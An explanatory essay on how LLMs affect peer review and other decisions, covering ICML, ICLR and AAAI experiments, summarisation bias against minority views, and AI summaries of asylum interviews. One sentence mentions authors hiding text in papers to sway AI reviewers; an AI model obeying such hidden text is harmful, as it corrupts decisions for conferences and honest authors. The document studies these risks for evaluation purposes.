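The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers for its 2026 meeting and had 17,886 reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run with the organisers on the main part of the programme. Each reviewer worked under one of two policies. The conservative policy banned LLMs from every stage of reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review.

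Authors could insist on the LLM ban, and reviewers could state a preference, so the organisers randomised only where nobody had objected. They first took the 16,877 papers whose authors would accept either policy and moved a random tenth to reviewers who could not use LLMs.

| Result | LLMs banned (1,686 papers) | LLMs allowed (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
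| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Only the difference in length, about 7%, was clearly larger than chance would produce.

The organisers also randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. These reviewers had no preference, and their assigned papers all allowed LLMs. Kim and colleagues compared the two groups on the 940 papers that had at least one review from each. The average scores differed by 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071), and reviewers' confidence differed by 0.004 points. Again, reviewers who could use an LLM wrote more, by about 5.5%.

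Area chairs rated the quality of many of the reviews. In the comparison between papers, they rated the permissive group's reviews 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and adjusting for length halved the difference. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people rated reviews more highly after researchers padded them without adding useful content. In the comparison within papers, the ratings did not differ.

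### How much the null result rules out

The result matters because many of these reviewers had read something close to a digest. About a third of the 1,311 reviewers who answered a survey after the review process said they had used an LLM to help them understand the paper (half had used an LLM, and 66.5% of those had used it this way). If LLM explanations generally made papers look better or worse, as the altered summaries did for shoppers, scores under the permissive policy should have changed. By a rough calculation from the number of papers, the policy could have raised the acceptance rate by at most about 2 percentage points or lowered it by at most about 3.

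Of the reviewers who used an LLM, 76.2% said it had improved their reviews and 57.2% said it had made them more confident. But the randomised groups hardly differed in confidence, and the area chairs saw little or no difference in quality. One reviewer admitted to having perhaps been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", but such changes evidently didn't shift judgments overall in either direction.

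Many reviewers in both groups broke the rules. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM anyway, often because of their workload. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as having the LLM identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. The true rates may be higher, because the survey was voluntary and excluded reviewers the organisers had caught. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, classified only 48.2% of sampled reviews from the randomised ban group as human-written, compared with 35.4% from the permissive group. Neither figure is exact, because such programs often mistake polished human writing for AI writing. The gap still suggests that the policy changed what reviewers did, though much less than its wording implies.

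Both policies also told reviewers to read the whole body of the paper. The LLM's explanation should have had little influence on reviewers who did so, just as the label on the beef had little influence on people once they had tasted it.

The within-paper comparison included only reviewers who had said they would work under either policy. The third of all reviewers who had asked to be allowed an LLM may rely on it more heavily. For 29.4% of the papers, the authors had refused LLM help altogether, so the experiment can't show how it would have affected those papers.

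The organisers randomised permission to use an LLM, but nobody controlled or recorded what the LLMs wrote about each paper, so Kim and colleagues couldn't compare reviewers who had read an accurate explanation with those who had read a slanted one. If LLMs described some papers too favourably and others too harshly, individual authors could gain or lose while the average stayed the same. Nghiem's team found such symmetric instability in résumé digests. Large swings would normally have widened the spread of papers' scores, but the standard deviation was almost the same under both policies, at 0.74 under the ban and 0.72 without it. Either the swings were small, or they replaced disagreements that reviewers would have had anyway.

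### Higher scores from AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024

An earlier analysis found that AI-assisted reviews do give papers higher scores. Russo Latona's team ran all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 through GPTZero, another detector of AI text, and estimated that reviewers had written at least 15.8% of them with AI help. On papers with both AI-assisted and human reviews, the AI-assisted ones gave scores 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. When an AI-assisted and a human review gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time.

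To estimate the effect on acceptance, Russo Latona and colleagues paired each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had none. The two papers had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores were identical. For example, a paper with human scores of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could be paired with one whose human scores were 6, 5 and 7. ICLR accepted the papers with an AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often. When the other scores averaged between 5 and 6, close to the threshold, the difference was 4.9 points. Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) report the same figures for scores and borderline papers in the peer-reviewed version. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) found that AI-assisted reviews are lenient mainly towards weaker papers.

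The findings from ICLR and ICML can both be true. Reviewers at ICLR chose whether to use AI, and those who did may already have been more generous or more hurried. Comparing two reviews of the same paper accounts for differences between papers but not between reviewers, whereas random assignment at ICML accounted for both.

The two analyses also measured different things. GPTZero is designed to detect reviews that an LLM wrote or reworked, while ICML allowed reviewers to use LLMs to help them read papers and polish reviews. Judging by the Pangram figures, the permissive policy raised the share of reviews with AI text by only about 13 percentage points. If each of those additional reviews had scored 0.14 points higher, the group's average would have risen by about 0.02 points (0.13 × 0.14), which is too little for the experiment to detect with a margin of error of 0.07.

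ICML's result sets a tighter limit on the effect of using an LLM in any way. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported some use, 69 percentage points more than under the ban. If the randomised reviewers behaved similarly, using an LLM raised scores by at most 0.071 / 0.69, or about 0.1 points, on average. The limit is higher if more reviewers broke the ban than admitted it. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that reading a paper with an LLM's help has little effect on average scores, but weak evidence about reviewers who let an LLM write the review.

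### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

A few months before ICML told its reviewers not to ask an LLM for a judgment, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) supplied an LLM's judgment of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main part of its 2026 conference. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues built the system on OpenAI's GPT-5 and describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar a paper. Each paper got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review contained a synopsis of the paper, a summary of its assessment, and detailed lists of strengths and weaknesses. It did not include a score or recommendation, and it did not replace any human reviewer.

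Authors and committee members sent in 5,834 survey responses, about a third of them on AI reviews and the rest on human ones. Of those who answered about the AI reviews, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2). But they also rated the AI reviews as more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors (by 0.22). In written comments, the most common complaint about the reviews was poor judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

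Overemphasizing minor issues can hurt a good paper even if every criticism is correct. Suppose a reviewer scores a paper's main contribution at +3 and its one notable flaw at −1, for an average of 1. If an AI review lists three more −1 flaws and the reviewer gives each full weight, the average falls to (3 − 4) / 5, or −0.2. A human reviewer might have noticed the same three flaws and not thought them worth writing down.

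The system also lost some of its findings when it condensed them. It examined each aspect of a paper in a separate pass, then combined the results into one review. To test it, Biswas and colleagues planted errors in copies of published papers. The pass on significance caught 53% of the 154 errors of that kind, but the finished review mentioned only 45%. For the other four kinds of error, the finished review caught at least as many as the dedicated pass. Overall, the finished review caught 64% of 783 planted errors, compared with 43% for a review written from a single prompt.

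Only 13.8% of the committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. But if three people read the AI review of each paper and each independently had a 13.8% chance of changing their view, at least one would do so for about 36% of papers. The survey figures come from volunteers' own reports, and people who rely on AI advice are often unaware of it, as Wilson's participants were. The answers also don't show whether the changes favoured the author. AAAI gave every paper an AI review, so the pilot had no comparison group and can't show how many decisions would have been different without the reviews.

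Labelling the review and giving it to the authors made the process more open than most uses of digests in hiring. But authors could reply to the review only if their paper passed the first round. The others received it with their rejection. Using AI to read papers also creates a new way to cheat, since an author can hide text in a paper to influence the AI.

AI can comment on a draft review and leave the reviewer to judge the paper. ICLR tried this in 2025 in a randomised trial, summarised by Kim and colleagues, with more than 20,000 reviews. Of the reviewers who received automated feedback, 27% revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which reviews had changed found the revised ones more informative.

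An experiment at the 2026 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) comes closer to testing how AI help affects a reviewer's reading. For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigns each participating reviewer to work without help, to chat freely with an LLM built into the reviewing site, or to chat with it under more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The conference's announcement describes this design but gives no results. The site logs every exchange, so researchers will be able to compare what the LLM wrote about a paper with the paper itself, which ICML's organisers could not do. The experiment covers only reviewers and authors who agreed to take part.

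### Summaries that overstate a finding

A reviewer who asks an LLM what a paper found may get a bolder claim than the paper makes. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that widen a claim: a result about a particular group becomes a statement about people in general, the past tense becomes the present, or a description becomes a recommendation. They call a conclusion with any of these features generalised.

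The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their LLM summaries, contained a generalised conclusion. The models first got a simple request for a summary, and then one with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
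| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse, but making the models' output less random reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared LLM summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the LLM summaries as in the experts', which did not differ reliably from the articles. But the people who summarised BBC news slanted a large share of their summaries, so how well an LLM compares with a human writer depends on the writer.

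The measure is strict enough to count changing "was associated" to "is associated" as an overgeneralisation, though many readers would hardly notice the change. Peters and Chin-Yee tested their newest models in March 2025, and reviewers have since had much stronger ones. But the newer models in their sample mostly did worse than the older ones, so progress alone may not have solved the problem.

Some of the examples would matter to a reviewer. The abstract of one trial reported that a procedure for patients with severely blocked leg arteries and no conventional surgical option "was safe and could be performed successfully." DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option" for such patients, turning a claim that doctors had carried out the procedure safely into a claim that it works.

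A summary like this may help the author at first, because a broad finding sounds more important than a narrow one. But if the reviewer mistakes the summary's claim for the author's and then reads the paper, the evidence will look too weak for the claim, and the reviewer may conclude that the author exaggerates. The author can point to the sentence they actually wrote if the review mentions the exaggerated claim, but has nothing to answer if the reviewer only lowers the score or trusts the rest of the paper less. ICLR keeps the reviews of every paper public, including rejected ones, so later readers may see the accusation too.

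Careful authors have the most to lose from AI summaries that leave out a paper's limits. If two papers report the same result and only one explains that it may not hold outside the group studied, such a summary makes them look alike, and the more careful author gets no credit for caution. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test how readers judge an author whose findings have been overstated, so these effects on an author's standing are plausible guesses.

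Part of the overstatement may come from which sections of a paper the LLM reads. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, an LLM rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion, where authors tend to put their doubts. The test covered one LLM and one publisher. A reviewer who pastes in only the abstract, perhaps to keep the full paper confidential, could get an overconfident summary even if the model summarises the abstract accurately.

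### Whether the work is new

Reviewers also have to judge whether a paper adds anything to earlier work, and 37.5% of the LLM users in ICML's survey used one to help review related work. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested how well current models do this. The test used 40 research questions from papers that the Conference on Language Modeling had just accepted, so its reviewers had already treated the work as new. The models could search earlier papers but not the accepted ones.

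When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. In its ordinary answers, it said so plainly for only 8%. It usually acknowledged that a question was open but described related work as having mostly answered it. All six leading systems tested had such a gap, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points. In a wider comparison of 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps, so an author can't count on better models to remove the problem.

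The models made new questions sound old mainly by exaggerating what earlier papers had done. They claimed 43 times that a cited paper had nearly answered one of the 40 questions, and 34 of these claims were wrong. When the models checked the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. An LLM that overstates findings can therefore harm an author both by making their paper seem to claim too much and by making earlier papers seem to leave too little to do.

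Zyskind tested answers to research questions rather than summaries of submitted papers, and used other AI models in place of human readers. After an answer that did not say the question was open, these models recommended explaining what the project added to earlier work 84% of the time, compared with 23% after a plain answer. They almost never recommended dropping the project. A human reviewer who has to score a paper's originality might react more strongly, or might know the field well enough to ignore the answer.

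Zyskind reduced the problem by building each answer from a template that began with the model's own yes-or-no judgment and then set out what the closest earlier paper had left unanswered. This raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Merely telling the models to state their judgment first helped much less, because their descriptions of earlier work still made the question sound partly answered. When all six systems worked from the same papers, the instruction raised the share of plain answers from 52% to 63%.

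## AI summaries of reviews for those who decide on papers

An area chair who reads a summary of the reviews is two steps away from the paper. Each reviewer has already reduced the paper to a page or so of judgments, and the summary reduces those pages to a paragraph. According to Sharma and colleagues, AAAI's pilot programme gives LLM summaries of the discussions between authors and reviewers to the people who write meta-reviews, the short texts in which area chairs explain their recommended decisions.

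### What the summary has to preserve

Suppose four reviewers judge a paper about a program that answers medical exam questions. Three find it competent and mildly useful, and score it +1. The fourth discovers that the test questions were also in the program's training data, so the program's high marks come from memory, and correctly scores the paper −3. An assistant then writes an accurate summary: "Reviews were mostly positive, although one reviewer raised a concern about the data."

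Under the averaging rule, the four judgments average 0. If the word "concern" makes the −3 read as −1, the average rises to 0.5, and an area chair who skips the second half of the sentence gets 1. Even 0 is too high, because if the main result is an artefact, there is nothing left to publish, whatever the other three reviewers liked about the paper.

The three-to-one count is also misleading. The decision on the paper depends on whether the training data is clean, and only one reviewer looked at the data. The other three never mentioned it.

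A better digest might read: "Three reviewers mildly favour acceptance and do not discuss the training data. Reviewer 4 lists test questions that appear in it, which would invalidate the main result. The authors have not replied on this point." It keeps each reviewer's position, how serious the objection is, and the evidence for it. Reporting whether the authors replied is just as important. If they had shown that only 12 of 10,000 questions overlapped and that removing them changed nothing, the objection would hardly matter, and omitting their reply would be unfair to them.

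### How area chairs settle disagreements

Reviewers often disagree. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, had an LLM sort the opinions in conference reviews by topic. They found that 64.5% of papers received both positive and negative opinions on how much they advance their field, 53.9% on novelty and 42.1% on soundness. These figures overstate disagreement between reviewers, because they include papers where a single reviewer praised one experiment and criticised another.

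Area chairs often go against the majority. *Exploring Multi-Document Information Consolidation for Scientific Sentiment Summarization* (Li, Lau and Hovy, 2024) counted each rating above 5 as a vote to accept and found that 23.7% of decisions differed from the majority vote. Some of these papers were probably rejected because the conference had limited room for papers with ratings of only 6. In other cases the area chair weighed the arguments. Reviewers of one paper called its novelty low or limited, and the authors replied that both the steps and their combination were new. In the meta-review, the area chair reached a conclusion that no count of opinions would have produced: the components were not novel, but using them to explain decisions in text-based games was.

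Li and colleagues propose that area chairs work in stages: they pick out the judgments in each document, group them by criterion, merge each group and then write the meta-review. To test whether a model could do the merging, the team gave GPT-4 the judgments on one criterion and asked it to predict the area chair's judgment. It was right 56% to 71% of the time, depending on the criterion. GPT-4 is an old model now, but the test shows that the merged judgment isn't obvious from the reviews.

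### How models merge conflicting opinions

Researchers developed much of the technology for summarising opinions by working with product reviews, where the aim is usually to report the majority view. In other settings, a system can go wrong by merging varied opinions into one overall sentiment, which *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) calls "opinion smoothing". The paper also explains that many systems treat frequency as a sign of importance, which pushes out views that few people hold. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for scientists, describes the same weakness in meta-reviews. When reviewers fundamentally disagree, LLMs often produce "diluted compromises" instead of taking a position that would need defending.

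Wang and colleagues tried to fix this by weighting opinions by their evidence. An LLM rates how specific, rational, well justified and plausible each opinion is, and the average of these ratings is the opinion's support score, from 0 to 1. Where reviewers conflict, opinions that score at least 0.5 keep their full weight. Lower-scoring opinions lose weight, down to half for the worst-supported opinion on the topic. The system then multiplies each weight by a quality score for the whole review and passes the results to the model that writes the meta-review.

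If Reviewer 4 of the exam-question paper documents the leak with examples, the objection keeps its full weight, however many reviewers disagree. But the reviewer might write only "the test data leaked into training", in a hurried review with a quality score of 0.6. If the objection's support score is then 0.4 and no other opinion on soundness scores lower, its final weight is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. Three polished approvals in reviews of quality 0.8 would each have a weight of 0.8. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could underemphasise a dissenting reviewer who has found an important flaw.

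Two people compared the resulting meta-reviews with those from four older methods on 104 papers, without knowing which method had produced each one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the new method averaged 4.56 for recognising disagreement, and the older ones between 2.43 and 3.64. For resolving it, the new method averaged 4.21 and the best older one 3.08. The raters judged whether the resolution was coherent and reasonable but didn't check which reviewer had been right about the paper, so a well-written dismissal of a correct objection could score highly.

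### Whether minority views survive

The largest test of how LLMs treat minority opinions comes from public consultations. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 models summarise 1,000 Americans' written opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life. Participants also said whether they thought their view differed from most people's. A small model trained on human ratings estimated how well a summary represented each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

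All 18 models represented self-described minority opinions less well than the rest. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on the open-ended question about AI. When the researchers instead used software to identify unusual opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by 0.001 to 0.002, so small group size alone doesn't explain the result. For comparison, the best and worst models' overall scores were about 0.07 apart.

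Part of the gap may come from how people wrote. Some self-described minority opinions were hesitant, and a vague opinion is hard to represent. One said that more data was needed to judge the tariffs. The scoring model also agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48).

A gap like this may not be a fault in a consultation, because the government also wants to know how many people hold each view. But in peer review, the number of reviewers who noticed a leak has no bearing on whether it happened. An area chair has only three or four reviews to summarise, so a summary has more room for each one. The consultation results can't show whether the gap would shrink with so few texts.

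A lone dissenter is usually wrong, at least among AI systems. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined debates between AI agents on questions with known answers. The agents split two to one on 39.1% of the questions, and the minority was right in 25.5% of those splits. Always following the majority therefore meant rejecting a correct answer on about 10% of all questions. A program trained on records of the debates overturned the majority 48 times and was right in 39 of those cases, raising accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Asking an LLM to judge the debates lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

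Human reviewers who dissent alone may be right more or less often than these agents. But if they are right about one time in four, an area chair should read the paper rather than simply obey or ignore the dissenter. A summary that describes the reviews as "mostly positive" gives the chair no reason to do so.

### MetaWriter: faster writing, unknown effect on decisions

*MetaWriter* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early tool for area chairs, built on language models older than ChatGPT. The tool highlighted passages in the reviews by topic, such as originality or clarity, listed key sentences from each review, and drafted a meta-review on request. The team trained it on reviews of 9,803 ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022.

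To guard against anchoring and over-reliance, the designers removed sentences in the draft that indicated a decision, and they intended users to decide before seeing it. Users had to copy any text they wanted from the draft by hand, and a warning appeared if their final version was too similar to it.

The 32 participants were machine learning researchers with experience as reviewers, but only six had written meta-reviews before. Each wrote one meta-review with the tool and one in a plain editor. The team chose two borderline papers, each with two weak recommendations to accept and one to reject. Two experienced meta-reviewers rated the results.

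| Measure | Plain editor | MetaWriter |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 20.1 minutes | 17.9 minutes |
| Time spent writing | 10.9 minutes | 7.9 minutes |
| Summary of the paper (0 to 2) | 1.37 | 1.90 |
| Coverage of the reviews (0 to 2) | 1.23 | 1.64 |
| Justification of the decision (0 to 2) | 1.08 | 1.52 |
| Length | 146 words | 182 words |

The tool saved three minutes of writing but only about two minutes overall, so participants spent slightly longer on everything else, including reading its output. One said they had to go back and forth to verify it.

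They had good reason to check, because one draft claimed that all the reviewers found the paper dense when only Reviewer 2 had said so. An area chair who trusted the draft would have mistaken one person's complaint for a consensus, the reverse of what happened to Reviewer 4's objection. While 87.5% of participants called the drafts useful, only half trusted them. The highlighting also influenced one participant, who paid more attention to two reviews because they had highlighted passages on originality and the third had none.

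None of this shows that the tool changed anyone's decision. Participants rejected the papers 79.7% of the time, as ICLR had done, but Sun and colleagues don't report separate figures for decisions made with and without the tool. One participant who wanted to accept a paper rewrote the draft in a more positive tone, so the draft didn't determine that decision. The higher ratings for justification don't show that decisions changed either, because a bad decision can come with a well-written explanation.

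Meta-reviews written with the tool were also more like one another and closer to the ones ICLR had published. Sun and colleagues suggest that the tool may have taught participants the community's standards. A simpler possibility is that the model was trained on the published meta-reviews used in the comparison. Both papers came from ICLR 2020, within the years of the training data, so their meta-reviews would have been included unless the team held them out.

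The team also interviewed six ICLR authors. Most did not object to an AI summary of the reviews, but they worried that a busy area chair would rely on the draft. One would be upset if a paper were "rejected solely based on the output of MetaWriter".

### AI-assisted meta-reviews and acceptance at ICLR

Many area chairs now use general-purpose LLMs. Sharma and colleagues estimate that up to 49% of ICLR 2025 meta-reviews contained substantial AI text. They analyzed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and classed a text as AI-assisted if its word frequencies suggested that an LLM had produced over 15% of it.

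Sharma and colleagues first tested whether AI-assisted reviewers favour AI-assisted papers. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews scored these papers 0.63 points higher than human reviews did, but scored other papers only 0.25 points higher. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, this 0.38-point gap shrank to about 0.1, which could be due to chance. The larger gap had looked like favouritism because AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more common among weak submissions.

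To test the LLM separately from the person using it, the team had GPT-4o review 540 ICLR 2025 papers by itself. It gave almost all of them a 6 or a 7 on the ten-point scale, regardless of how human reviewers rated them. For papers written without AI help, its scores averaged 1.6 points above the human scores. A summary of several such reviews would call them "mostly positive" for nearly every paper, and even a careful summary couldn't show which papers were stronger, because that information wasn't in the reviews. Reviewers who used an LLM but set their own scores were much better at telling strong papers from weak ones than GPT-4o alone.

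For meta-reviews, Sharma and colleagues compared papers with the same average score, spread of scores and subject area. Papers with an AI-assisted meta-review were more likely to be accepted, by 0.214 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds by about 1.24. A paper with a 50% chance of acceptance would then have about 55%. In their model, raising a paper's average score by only 0.06 points has the same effect. The published margin of error, ±0.01, looks much too narrow. With roughly 19,000 papers, the margin for this kind of comparison could not be smaller than about ±0.06.

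The association doesn't show that AI help caused the extra acceptances. ICML assigned help at random in its experiment with reviewers, but nobody did so here. Area chairs may decide first, then use an LLM for acceptances, which mainly require a summary, and write the rejections themselves. More lenient area chairs may also be keener to use LLMs. Sharma and colleagues raise both possibilities. The detector could also contribute to the association, because if LLMs overuse words of praise, a favourable meta-review will look more like AI text, whoever wrote it. The listed controls also don't include the year, although AI use rose from 2024 to 2025 and the scores needed for acceptance may have changed.

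GPT-4o wrote meta-reviews on its own, using the reviews of 230 papers and an explanation of the rating scales. Its meta-reviews were far harsher than those of the area chairs.

| Actual meta-review | Papers | Accepted by ICLR | Accepted by GPT-4o | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 108 | 40.7% | 17.6% | 76.9% |
| AI-assisted | 122 | 51.6% | 20.5% | 68.9% |
| All | 230 | 46.5% | 19.1% | 72.6% |

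ICLR accepted all 44 papers that GPT-4o accepted. In all 63 disagreements, ICLR accepted a paper that GPT-4o rejected, and many of these papers were borderline. If area chairs had copied recommendations like these, they would have accepted fewer papers in AI-assisted meta-reviews than in human ones, but they accepted more. Sharma and colleagues conclude that area chairs don't simply hand the decision to the LLM. That is reasonable, but an area chair's own prompt might produce a different recommendation. A summary could also influence an area chair who never asked for a recommendation, and the data don't record what area chairs read.

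The same model was too generous as a reviewer and too strict as an area chair. So an employer or a conference can't assume that an LLM that is lenient in one task will be lenient in another, even when both tasks concern the same papers.

### What area chairs want from AI

How much a digest matters probably depends on how an area chair works. For *Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people who had served as area chairs for ICLR. Some spent about ten minutes on a paper, and others 45 minutes to several hours. Fourteen drew on their seniority, read papers themselves and argued for promising ideas. Others acted more like judges, listening to all sides and following the reviewers' consensus. Five worried about whether they had the right to overrule reviewers. A digest is likely to matter most to area chairs who read little else, as with shoppers and recruiters.

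Area chairs also differed in which reviews they trusted. Eighteen relied on long, detailed reviews that gave concrete evidence and whose writers joined the discussion. Five looked for reviewers whose expertise matched the topic, and three used the authors' replies to judge the reviews. A summary written in one even style hides most of these cues, because it can reduce a careful two-page objection and a one-line complaint to sentences of the same length.

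The researchers showed the area chairs mock-ups of four tools. One labelled each argument in a review by topic and as positive or negative. Most area chairs liked it, although several feared that it would reduce the decision to counting pros and cons. Another linked each comment to the relevant part of the paper and the authors' response, and 12 thought it would save time. Eight were enthusiastic about scores for the quality of each review, but others feared that wrong scores would lead them to discount good reviews.

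The fourth mock-up was a summary of all the reviews, and 12 area chairs found it useful. It used the reviewers' own sentences, sorted them into agreements and disagreements, and put points that only one reviewer had made under a separate heading. That layout would have kept Reviewer 4's objection, though perhaps at the bottom of the page among minor remarks. Six area chairs worried that a generated summary would invent content or misstate how important an argument was.

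The interviewees most resisted an "automatic AC" that would do the area chair's job. They wanted a person to make the decision, and they thought a meta-review should give authors feedback beyond a summary of the reviews. Several objected to software that cut up and rearranged reviews, preferring to see the text as written. The researchers had deliberately left out any tool that made the decision, so these objections come from the conversations and not from a direct comparison. The interviews took place in August and September 2023, and all 27 interviewees were AI experts who had agreed to talk, out of 540 people the team had emailed. Area chairs today have had three more years with much better models and may be less wary.

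Seven area chairs wanted AI to take over chasing reviewers who don't respond. This would also make digests more accurate. Twenty-two of the 27 said that reviewers often stop responding after submitting their reviews, even when the authors have answered them. The file then doesn't show whether the reviewer accepts the answer, and a digest should report that the reviewer didn't respond, without guessing their view. *Position* (2025), which argues for AI support throughout peer review, proposes tools that trace whether a reply resolved a specific objection and link score changes to the reasons given, which is possible only if the reviewer returns to the discussion.

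Some researchers want to replace the fixed summary with a conversation. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey, describes early systems that predicted acceptance or rejection and then wrote a text to match the prediction. It also describes recent work that treats meta-reviewing as a dialogue grounded in the documents. An area chair could ask such a system whether anyone had checked the training data, but may not think to ask after reading only "mostly positive".

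The area chairs suggested a simpler check, in which reviewers confirm that the summary represents their arguments. Reviewer 4 would see at once that "a concern about the data" was too weak, and could correct it before the area chair decided. The authors could also check whether the summary included their reply.

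## Asylum interviews and care records summarised for caseworkers

A person refused asylum may have to return to the country they fled, whereas an author rejected by one conference can send the paper to another. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides asylum claims, and its caseworkers now have AI summaries of the interviews in which claimants explain why they left. English councils use similar models to write and summarise notes about older people who need care.

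### What the caseworker receives

A caseworker decides a claim using the interview transcript, any other documents and the government's notes on conditions in the claimant's country. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The department's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses an LLM to extract and summarise information from the transcript, so that a caseworker can get to know a case, or return to it, more quickly. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, identify the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises country information.

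In the Home Office's pilot version, the digest had no references to the transcript. The designers left them out to keep the tool simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence therefore had to search the transcript for its source.

In an invented interview, a claimant says that police came to the family home twice. Forty questions later, the claimant adds that on the second visit the police had a warrant naming the claimant. A digest that says "police visited the family home on two occasions" is accurate, but it omits the detail showing that the police wanted this person in particular. The claimant also says, "I think I left in March, I had been in hiding for weeks." If the digest shortens this to "left in March" and a travel document is dated April, honest uncertainty looks like a contradiction, and a caseworker may take it as a sign that the story is untrue.

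A summary also can't include what the interview never covered. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports on an inspection by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors this part of the Home Office. Inspectors found files in which caseworkers had asked claimants to limit their answers and had not properly explored important facts. Between October 2024 and June 2025, 17.7% of completed interviews needed a follow-up interview.

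### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office ran two eight-week pilots of the summarisation tool in the same two casework units, which it chose because they were available. In May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 formed a comparison group. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. Over both pilots, the users logged 334 cases and the comparison group 95.

Caseworkers using the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies about 72 minutes without the digest and 49 with it. The caseworkers reported these time savings themselves. Some users said they saved little time because the digest had no source references.

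Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. They withdrew 9% for inaccuracies or missing information, and those cases went ahead without the tool.

The Home Office also surveyed the users, but few replied. The first survey received 26 responses, a 43% response rate. The second received only six, which the Home Office left out of its analysis. Of the 26 people who answered the first survey, 20 (77%) said the digest helped them understand a case quickly and 17 (65%) wanted to keep using the tool, but only 11 (42%) thought it gave them the right amount of information.

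The Home Office says that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Campaigners have since reported this as 23% of caseworkers, but only 26 people answered the survey, so the figure represents six people.

### Whether the decisions stayed as good

The evaluation concludes that the tool "did not impact on decision quality", based on quality checks on a sample of decisions from each group. The checkers upheld a similar share in both groups, and none of their reasons for faulting a decision concerned the tool.

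The caseworkers in the pilots never used the digests that the specialists had withdrawn. The pilots tested an LLM together with a specialist who read all its work, so the result applies only to that combination and can't show what happens when a caseworker receives one of the faulty 9% of digests.

The numbers were also too small to reveal anything but a large effect. The Home Office does not report how many decisions it checked. Suppose it had checked all 429 and found 54% of them satisfactory, the rate that Tuckett's inspectors calculated for the service in the year to October 2025. The margin of error for the difference between the groups would be:

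Margin = 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 × (1/334 + 1/95)) ≈ 0.11

The share of wrong decisions could therefore have risen by up to about 11 percentage points without being reliably detected. With 50 decisions from each group, that figure would be about 20 points. A realistic increase would be much smaller. If nobody had withdrawn the faulty 9% of summaries, and a quarter of them had led to a wrong decision, the share of wrong decisions would have risen by only about 2 points, though that would still be a disaster for the people concerned.

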